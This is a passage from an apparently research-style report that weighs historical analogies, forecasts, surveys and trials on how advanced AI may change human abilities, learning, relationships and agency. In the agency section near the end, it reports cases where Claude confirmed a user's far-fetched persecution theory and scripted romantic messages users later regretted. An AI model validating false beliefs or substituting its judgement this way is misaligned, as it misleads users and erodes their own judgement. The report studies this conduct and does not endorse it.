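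Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer data to dispute part of this. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker. But measured by the prices of the goods workers produced, wages roughly kept up with output per worker, so labour's share of national income changed little. On his account, workers fell behind mainly because the things they bought became more expensive relative to the things they made.

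Industrialisation looks worse when judged by people's heights than by their wages. Britons' heights fell to one of their lowest recorded levels during the industrial revolution, according to an article in UnHerd, while working hours rose and health in the industrial cities got worse. Yet the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* reports that real wages grew fastest in industrial areas and that British workers were better paid than workers in the rest of Europe and in Asia. A family could move to a mill town, earn enough to buy more, and still raise shorter children, because height depends on how much children eat and how much of that nutrition is used up by illness and work.

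Historians can estimate wages, rents and heights, but these estimates can't settle whether that family was better off, because they don't show how many shillings an inch of a child's height is worth. Even calling economic growth a success requires deciding what it is for. Floud's *A Tall Story?* describes growth as merely a means to more consumption, and Southey would also have objected to that.

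Industrialisation eventually made ordinary people in Britain much richer. According to Econlib, economists now argue only about when the improvement began. Optimists favour the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier, and pessimists the 1840s or 1850s. People born after the improvement can naturally treat this as a question of timing, but a mill worker who died in 1840 would have gained nothing from an improvement that began in 1850. Life expectancy at birth was only about 42 years in 1841, so if the pessimists are right, many people spent their whole lives in the transition without benefiting from it.

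### The limits of the analogy

These cases are too few to support a reliable forecast. Suppose all three turned out well. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a short record, says that after *s* good outcomes in *n* trials, the probability that the next will be good is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If all three past transitions turned out well, the estimated probability that the next one will too is 4/5, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it goes badly. If Diamond is right and farming counts as a bad outcome, that probability falls to 3/5.

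Even these figures are too generous. The formula assumes that the cases are independent and all of the same kind, but industrial Britain was already a farming society with a written language. Another problem is that historians discuss these three transitions because they lasted and spread. If a society adopted something new and then collapsed, that change is much less likely to be listed among the great advances.

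Nearly all the people who judge these transitions are also descended from those who adopted them, and their hindsight may be distorted in the same ways as that of people living after an AI transition. Farmers drove foragers off most good land, so few of the foragers' descendants are left to give an opinion. Diamond quotes one, a Bushman in the Kalahari who was asked why he had not taken up farming like his neighbours and replied that there were plenty of mongongo nuts. Judgements of literacy may be biased in a similar way, since anyone who reads the criticism of writing in Plato's *Phaedrus* is already literate.

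Bones and wage records help here because what they show, such as the length of a farmer's thigh bone, doesn't depend on whether people were content or had grown used to their lives. Such measurements are the best reason to take history seriously as evidence, although someone still has to decide whether to measure people's bones or the temples they built.

The most important difference from an advanced AI transition is that none of these earlier transitions involved anything more capable than a human being. Ploughs and books were useful only when people used them, and British employers needed more workers than ever in 1850. If wages caught up partly because this demand gave workers bargaining power, the British experience is a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do the work without people.

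Horses may be a closer parallel than mill workers. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. An observer in 1870 could have concluded from decades of evidence that engines created work for horses. Then motor vehicles took over the remaining work, and most of the jobs disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can vote, own shares and anticipate the change. But it shows that machines can create work for decades and then eliminate it once they can do the whole job.

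## Evidence from forecasts and opinion surveys

Some forecasts of the social effects of inventions are now old enough for historians to check. Researchers have also asked thousands of people how they expect AI to affect human beings by 2035. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the most ambitious forecasts must fail for a logical reason.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target was "historicism", his name for the view that history follows a course which people can work out in advance. An article in Mises Wire gives the argument in three steps:

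1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step needs the most defence. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, consulting a superintelligent machine would not solve the problem, because it could not foresee its own later discoveries either.

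Popper rejected unconditional prophecy about anything that depends on new knowledge, but he accepted some social prediction. Economists can still say what will happen under stated conditions, and they can rule out some outcomes. For example, they can predict that if machines translate as well as people for a hundredth of the price, most employers will stop hiring translators. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The increase in work for horses that railways had created by 1870 was such a trend.

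Still, people can often foresee that something will be achieved without knowing how. According to Elon University's history of the telephone, the journalist Kate Field predicted in 1878 that two people talking by telephone hundreds of miles apart would eventually see each other. She made this prediction without knowing how to build a video call. Macaulay similarly forecast a century of rising living standards without naming the inventions that would bring this about.

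Popper's argument therefore applies mainly to effects that depend on the details of a discovery. An AI transition would probably have many such effects, because it would speed up discovery. But if undiscovered knowledge were the only obstacle to prediction, people who already had a new device should have predicted its effects fairly well.

### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied what people between 1876 and the Second World War expected the telephone to do. Some of their forecasts, which Elon University lists from his 1983 book, were good. People said the telephone would take business from the post office, help doctors and fire brigades, and let people move out of the cities. They also said it would reduce loneliness, ruin the art of writing and bring world peace.

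John J. Carty, later chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, was more accurate about technology than about its social effects. In 1891 he thought telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, with a range limited in theory only by the curve of the Earth. He also expected a world telephone system to give all peoples a common language, or at least a common understanding of languages, and join them in one brotherhood. He was right about wireless telephony, but two world wars followed his prediction of brotherhood.

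Journalists and reformers made a similar mistake about crime, predicting that the telephone would defeat it. The police and the people who built the system knew more and made no such claim. Pool was more troubled by how few serious forecasts of social effects he could find. Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, predicted the system itself better than most. In 1878 he described homes and shops connected through a central office, much as pipes already connected them to gas and water.

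Many able people expected the telephone to be a broadcasting medium. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) recounts that Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy by telephone. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that offered news, concerts and lectures and gained more than 6,000 subscribers. Broadcasting by telephone made sense until radio did it better. Popper's argument explains the failed forecast well, since nobody in 1876 could have allowed for radio.

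It doesn't explain why the telephone industry misjudged its own customers. Women were especially keen users, and the industry vigorously discouraged their use of the telephone before it learned to promote it. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that the telephone supported a wide network of friendships and eased the loneliness of rural life, according to a summary of his book *America Calling*. The companies needed no new science to foresee this, only knowledge of what people would enjoy doing with a telephone, which they learned by watching their customers.

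The forecasts of less loneliness therefore look roughly right, at least for the countryside. But Pool warned that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", because it is hard to tell what the telephone caused. He noted that it helped make both skyscrapers and suburbs possible, but cars and lifts spread in the same decades, and there is no twentieth century without telephones to compare. The assessment also depends on when it is made. Pool called his a retrospective assessment, but after he published it, mobile phones made the telephone a work in progress again, as a blog post on ibiblio points out. People judging an AI transition a century later would have the same difficulties, even if none of them had adapted to it.

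### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a closer precedent because its critics predicted damage to human nature in the evaluative sense. Leon Kass argued in 1971 that nobody could ethically try it, because the first children would bear any harm and could not consent to the risk. He also feared that moving conception into the laboratory would weaken the meaning of parenthood and lead people to select and manufacture children. The theologian Paul Ramsey wanted an absolute prohibition.

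The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, and more than ten million others have been born since. IVF children have slightly higher rates of some birth defects, and more of them have been born early, partly because clinics used to transfer several embryos at once. Bostrom is right that the predicted psychological damage did not appear. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues followed IVF children to the age of 18 and found them as well adjusted as other children.

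Kass's predictions about what IVF would lead to were much more accurate. Clinics now test embryos for disease, some companies offer to rank them by genetic risk or predicted traits, and women carry other people's babies under contract. He expected this to degrade parenthood. Most people who use IVF would say it hasn't, and that they simply wanted a child. A critic could answer that they have grown used to something that ought to disturb them, which is again the worry about adaptive preferences. Golombok's findings count against that answer, because researchers can observe whether a child is anxious or a mother is warm without asking whether anyone approves of IVF.

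The warnings may still have been useful even though the predictions failed, because a warning can lead people to prevent the harm it describes. Britain, for example, has licensed fertility clinics since 1991, and doctors learned to transfer fewer embryos. Kass's first objection also depended little on prediction. He said the first attempt would be a gamble with somebody else's life, and Louise Brown's good health doesn't show that he was wrong about that.

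IVF also spread slowly enough for doctors to study the first children before most of the others were conceived. If an AI transition changed everyone's childhood within ten years, there would be no time for such study.

### Scoring the futurists

Stories about bad predictions are a poor guide to how often people predict badly, because people remember the funny ones. The economist Nathan Rosenberg told a conference in 1994 that the future had been "obviously not obvious" to those who saw most major inventions arrive, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. In one of his examples, patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories at first thought the laser was irrelevant to telephones. But Rosenberg limited a paper on the subject to technologies that turned out to matter, so his examples tend to be of people who expected too little. According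 to the essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, forecasters usually expect too much. Predictions of helicopter commuting and underwater cities, for example, have not come true.

A fairer method is to score every prediction on an old list. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This is encouraging for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do.

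Scorers can disagree badly about the same predictions. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of the predictions he had made for 2009 and gave himself a score of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, who studies forecasts about AI, asked volunteers to judge a sample of them, and they rated only about half as true. Armstrong's volunteers also rated more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as false. Kurzweil knew what he had meant, which helps in interpreting a vague prediction but also makes it tempting to score it generously.

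Much of the difficulty in scoring forecasts comes from their dates. In 1912 the writer S. C. Gilfillan predicted cheap moving pictures with sound in every home, and wrote of "the home theatre of 1930". Hardly anyone had one in 1930, but most American homes had a television by the late 1950s. A strict scorer would mark him wrong because of the date, while a generous one would credit him with foreseeing television. The strict score is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a cinema in 1925, because that decision depends on when home viewing will arrive.

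Accuracy percentages also don't show what the predictions were about. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of things such as machines and materials. A forecaster could do this well without mentioning the people who use the technology. Suppose a futurist makes eight predictions about what AI will be able to do and two about whether people will still govern themselves and enjoy each other's company. If she gets only the first eight right, she scores 80% despite missing the two that matter for judging what the transition did to human nature.

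According to Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, an online guide to the literature, people have predicted technologies poorly and their implications even worse. The telephone fits this pattern. Lists of scored predictions provide little evidence about how well people predict implications, because few of the predictions are about people. The steady fall in the cost of computing made one kind of forecast easy, but no comparable trend helps predict how friendship will fare.

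### Disputes about AI as disputes about history

Experts disagree about AI more than they might if past forecasts gave clear guidance. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this is largely because experts hold different views of how technology develops over long periods. "Transformationalists" think continued AI development will profoundly change society, while "skeptics" doubt it. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions that they think science cannot settle: whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating.

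The third question divides Kurzweil from the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula for an S-curve is:

*N*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the speed of growth and *t*₀ is when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Well before *t*₀, the formula gives almost the same values as the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). The two differ by only 1% when growth has reached 1% of the ceiling, so early data can't show which curve a technology is on. By the halfway point the exponential is twice as high, so good data could be used to distinguish them. But Fisher and Severini note that research on such long stretches of history lacks a cohesive framework for analysing evidence. Kurzweil and Modis still disagree, although much of Kurzweil's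 data came from Modis.

Both camps have made wrong forecasts by extrapolating from curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the rate at which coal output doubled, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72%, but it now stands at about 92% in the United States. He had called his forecast notional, and he was right that a percentage of the population must have a ceiling.

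Fisher and Severini's evidence is a close reading of what the two camps have written. It shows that assumptions about history appear in the arguments, but without an experiment or a survey it is harder to say how much of the disagreement those assumptions cause. Evidence since January 2025 has also resolved some of the disagreement. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that machines which learn from human behaviour could do better than humans. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. These results don't refute the view of some philosophers that only living things can truly think, but a translator can lose her job to a machine whether or not it truly thinks.

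They also set aside whether a transformation would be good or bad, a question on which background assumptions probably matter even more. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own fears partly to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini add that believing AI is inevitable can help make it so, since states and companies that expect somebody to build it will race to be first.

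Expert surveys can be biased by who responds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used polls to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that these polls had a response rate of 31%, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters themselves. People who attend a conference on human-level AI are more likely than others to think it is coming.

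### What people expect by 2035

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed technology experts with questions directly about human nature. The Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035* describes them as a select group. The center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports that 301 of them answered questions about 12 human traits. The center asked how a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" would affect each trait by 2035, compared with a time when people did not use advanced AI tools.

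In July 2025 the center put the same traits to 1,005 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, as described in Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*. The table gives the percentages who expected mostly negative or mostly positive change:

| Trait | Experts, negative | Experts, positive | Public, negative | Public, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
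| Social and emotional intelligence | 50 | 14 | 55 | 9 |
| Willingness to think deeply | 50 | 21 | 53 | 14 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48 | 16 | 43 | 17 |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45 | 12 | 49 | 8 |
| Acting independently | 44 | 29 | 49 | 11 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39 | 18 | 42 | 9 |

On each of nine traits, between 36% and 50% of the experts expected negative change. That is not a majority on any of them, although the center wrote in its summary that "most" expected it. Optimists outnumbered pessimists on the other three traits, by 42% to 29% on curiosity and learning, 40% to 30% on decisions and problem-solving, and 39% to 30% on creativity.

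The public was more pessimistic than the experts about those three as well. Pew Research Center found the same pessimism in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at certain things. On creative thinking, 53% said worse and 16% said better. The figures were 50% and 5% for forming meaningful relationships, and 38% and 29% for solving problems. Pew's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* adds that 40% expected people to get worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% expected them to get better.

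Part of the gap between the experts and Pew's respondents may come from the wording. An expert who thinks about "Humanity-Plus-AI" might count what a person can do with a machine's help, while "people's ability to think creatively" suggests what she can do herself. Someone who writes excellent songs with AI and none without it would count as more creative in the first sense and perhaps less in the second. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Elon's public survey covered the same list of traits as its expert canvass and found more pessimism among the public.

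Fear of the unfamiliar does not easily explain the public's pessimism. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, though they hear more about AI and use it more often. Among those under 30, 61% expected people to get worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were more often unsure. Pew Research Center's *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked than in the United States.

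### What the surveys measure

These surveys measure people's expectations about 2035. Pew recruits its respondents by randomly sampling home addresses, so it can estimate with some confidence what American adults think, but this does not show whether their expectations are correct.

Elon's canvasses of experts can't support even the first kind of claim. Anderson and Rainie (2026) state in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that the 2026 canvass used a non-scientific method and a nonrandom sample. The center invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 answered at least part of the canvass. Of those, 45%, or about 174 experts, said people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, once AI played a much larger role in their lives. If the center invited exactly 4,000, the share of all invited experts who held this view could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the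 others did, to about 95%, if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, but experts who fear for human resilience may well be the ones most willing to write about it.

Asking people who they think will win an election can produce a good forecast even when the sample is unrepresentative, because each person knows how some friends and neighbours intend to vote. People asked about AI's effects in 2035 have no comparable information. Experts know more than the public about what AI systems can do, but that may not help them predict how those systems will change people. The telephone industry understood its technology well, yet did not foresee how much people would use it to socialise.

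Expectations can also shift faster than the facts behind them. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that nearly two-thirds of American adults said AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, although daily users were pleased with how useful it was.

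In the 2026 expert canvass, 33% of the experts expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI once it was much more advanced, 31% expected the reverse, and 33% expected an equal mixture. Many also wrote that people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. If they are right, people's satisfaction with AI in 2035 would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing.

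The surveys are better evidence of what people now value. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Respondents raised that worry themselves, whereas Elon's researchers chose the 12 traits in their survey. In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own. *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) reports that only 22% agreed and 45% disagreed. Respondents may be wrong about how it would feel, but their answers record that they want their purposes to be their own, and people born after a transition might not think to ask whether theirs are.

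## Evidence from trials and records of present AI use

The surveys asked people to guess how AI will change human abilities. Researchers can also measure its effects on current users, though good studies are still scarce. In WTOP News' *When it comes to AI in DC-area classrooms* (2026), Lily Fesler of Stanford University counts only about 20 high-quality studies of AI's effects in schools.

### Learning

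Three large trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had conflicting results. The most favourable, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution. Students in those classrooms ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

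Students who were already good at maths gained most. The estimates imply that a student who began one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Gemini was also just one part of the treatment, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Teachers planned each Gemini lesson in four steps, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, while the other classes had their usual lessons.

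*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer trial in Tennessee, which followed students in 18 middle schools over two school years. Students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints rather than answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. This comparison is indirect, because no group used Khan Academy alone. But how students used the tutor also suggests that it contributed little. Although 96% of students tried it, the median student contacted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

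At the University of Maryland, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer their students an AI study assistant. Playtech.ro's *AI la facultate* reports that among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those with access finished 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale, or 0.37 standard deviations. Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

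The Maryland result is odd because only 14.6% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it had affected only them, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37, which is not credible. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and the study's senior author, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that students may have taken the offer of an official assistant as a sign that AI was acceptable, and so turned to other AI tools. Differences between instructors could also explain part of the drop, since only 30 were randomised.

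A fourth trial had the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI activities, such as role-plays with simulated clients and tutors for exam practice. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later. The activities raised scores in supervised exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. But these instructors had volunteered, and the researchers left out ten sets of class results because students could have used AI in the exams, a sensible rule that they had not registered in advance.

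The gains were larger where teachers built AI into their courses than where students could choose whether to use it. This may be the main reason the results differed, but the trials also differed in other ways. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so students there may have had less help available without Gemini. The Maryland study used final grades, while the others used tests. Students gained little from Khanmigo although it withheld answers, which is evidence against the popular idea that a tutor works if it withholds them. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* that unrestricted access to a tutor worked better than making students read on their own first.

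AI can teach people who are trying to learn. In *StudentBench* (2026), students with AI tutors and students with human tutors made equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. But many people use AI to complete a task, and whatever they learn is a by-product.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than those who just had it write the code, though people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

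The experiment covered one short session, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up within a month. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer needs to check AI-written code.

### Professional skill

People might lose a skill by leaving the work to AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

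Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a hypothesis to test, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes. One of the study's figures supports his caution. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, which was also below the earlier rate. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If detection fell in Poland even with AI's help, the patients or the working conditions may have changed as well. The centres were also doing many more examinations by then, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

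Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, ran a better-planned study in Norway. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 examinations in total. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the Polish one:

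| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. In Poland the odds fell by about 27%, just outside that range. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

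Training with AI may even improve later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports this improvement in records of six doctors, but with so few doctors, the difference could easily have had other causes.

The board game Go provides an older and more encouraging example. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play rose markedly after AI surpassed human players, and that players more often tried moves nobody had recorded before.

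A program did the rating, so some of the improvement may just be imitation of programs. Still, professionals have a strong reason to learn from AI because they study with it and then compete without it. A doctor whose screen highlights every suspicious patch has less reason to learn from the AI.

Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. AI had changed what being good at Go meant to him without taking away his ability to play, and rating his moves would not have detected that change.

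### What people can do once the help is gone

Someone who does worse without AI may have lost a skill or may simply be missing a useful tool, as an accountant would be without a spreadsheet. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose measuring what they call Residual Human States. A residual human state is whatever a person carries forward from working with AI, including skills, habits, biases and self-knowledge, compared with what she would have carried forward from some other history. In simplified notation, the residual at time *h* after the work ends is:

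*R*(*h*) = *X*₁(*h*) − *X*₀(*h*)

Here *X*₁ is her state after working with AI, and *X*₀ is what it would have been after the alternative, such as practising alone. Suppose she scores 60 on a test, works with AI for a year and scores 60 again. If practising alone would have brought her to 70, the residual is −10, but a before-and-after comparison would show no change. Such a comparison could also lead us to attribute to AI a decline that would have happened anyway, which is the main worry about the Polish study.

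Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make four claims about these residuals:

- Different abilities can change in different directions. Medical trainees who had worked with a biased AI system later repeated its bias without it, but were slightly more accurate on some other cases.
- The effect depends on how people work with the AI, as the tutoring trials suggest.
- Good results with AI don't guarantee good results later. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that a maths tutor greatly improved Turkish students' practice scores but made no detectable difference to their exam results. A second group with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, though that finding is statistically fragile.
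- The residual can fade, last or grow after the AI use ends, so one test straight afterwards is not enough.

Ordinary records seldom contain the measurement this proposal needs. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* describes Igor Chirikov's study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and coding. The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. An employer who looked only at transcripts might think these graduates had become more able.

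Under the proposal, people still have to decide which abilities matter. It doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against bias, for example, so it doesn't determine whether the medical trainees ended up better or worse overall.

In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), an essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people have always let some skills go when tools took over the work, and that losing a skill need not be a loss overall. How well the person and the tool perform together is often what matters. He is more concerned about losing skills that people would need if the tool failed, and most concerned about "constitutive" de-skilling, the erosion of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy that help to make us human. These capacities belong to what this report calls human nature in the evaluative sense.

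Breast screening supports his point about tools. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A woman whose cancer is found early benefits even if her radiologist gets slightly worse at reading scans without AI. But doctors working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. In another trial, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

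Appiah's distinction is harder to apply to skills through which people exercise judgement. Doctors develop judgement by diagnosing patients, and programmers by working out why code fails. A person who handed all such tasks to AI would have few chances left to practise judgement, even if each task might look safe to hand over on its own.

### Relationships

People practise empathy mostly with each other, so it matters whether AI companions add to human company or replace it. A 2026 Gallup study surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

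The link with loneliness does not show that AI friendship causes it, because lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend. If 20 of 100 young people are lonely, and 10 of them and 23 of the other 80 use an AI companion, then 33 use one altogether, as in Gallup's study. About 30% of the users are then lonely, compared with 15% of the non-users, even if AI has had no effect on anyone. The gap would remain even if AI made the lonely users slightly less lonely, as long as they still counted as lonely. Moving to a new town could also produce such a link, by leaving someone both lonely and with few people to talk to.

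Following the same people for several years would show which came first. Randomly offering some of them an AI companion would be better, but young people who weren't offered one could get one anyway if they wanted it.

The tutoring trials provide a little experimental evidence about whether AI use reduces human contact. Maryland Today reports that access to the study assistant may have reduced students' visits to instructors and time with classmates. One instructor in the 19-university trial likewise noticed fewer emails and office visits, although students there learned more. Some of those visits were probably about deadlines and are no great loss in themselves, but a student who comes to ask about a deadline may stay to talk about what she wants to do with her life.

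### Agency

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI system Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it leaves people with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not really theirs, or actions that do not fit their own values. An AI system sorted the conversations so that the researchers could study them without reading private messages one by one.

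Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, about one in 2,100 of distorting their value judgements, and about one in 6,000 of distorting their actions. In some of these cases, Claude confirmed a user's far-fetched theory about being persecuted. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word, and some of those users later regretted it. Because so many people use AI, even low rates can mean many cases. A billion such conversations would include about 770,000 with a severe risk to the user's beliefs.

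Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Their ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. A person who believes something false does not know that anything has gone wrong. These ratings are direct evidence that people's approval may be a poor way to judge an AI transition.

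In most cases, Sharma and colleagues could measure only the potential for harm, since a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. They also couldn't compare these users with what they would have done without AI. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have asked a domineering sister. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were using Claude or because users had started to trust it with more personal problems. The study also covers only individual conversations, so it can't test the theory of gradual disempowerment, which is about institutions.

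### From present users to a transition

The programmers worked with AI for about an hour, the students in Sierra Leone for eight weeks, and the students in Tennessee for two school years. Nobody has grown up with advanced AI from infancy. If using it slightly weakened people's patience or curiosity each year, the loss might be too small for any of these trials to detect but very large after 30 years. Benefits could also grow over time, since teachers in the 19-university trial were still learning how to use AI well.

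Most of the trials used AI systems that are already out of date. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A better tutor might notice that a student was stuck before she asked for help, which would remove the main obstacle in Tennessee. A better assistant might also make so few errors that a programmer never learned to find them.

Each study also measures only one or a few capacities. A transition could make people worse at arithmetic, better at music and less patient with their children, and no test score would show whether these changes had enhanced or diminished human nature overall.

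All the trials took place in societies that still reward human skill. The students in Sierra Leone had exams to pass, the programmers had careers ahead of them, and professional Go players had tournaments that excluded machines. An AI transition could remove many of these reasons to learn. A trial can compare classrooms with and without an AI tutor, but both are in the same economy, so it can't show how hard children would study if no employer needed what they knew.

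Finally, the people in these studies could stop using the AI. Researchers can compare a doctor's work with and without AI only while hospitals still let her work without it, and they can estimate a residual only while some people live the other way. If every hospital came to rely on AI and stopped teaching doctors to search for polyps by eye, nobody could repeat the last phase of the Norwegian trial.

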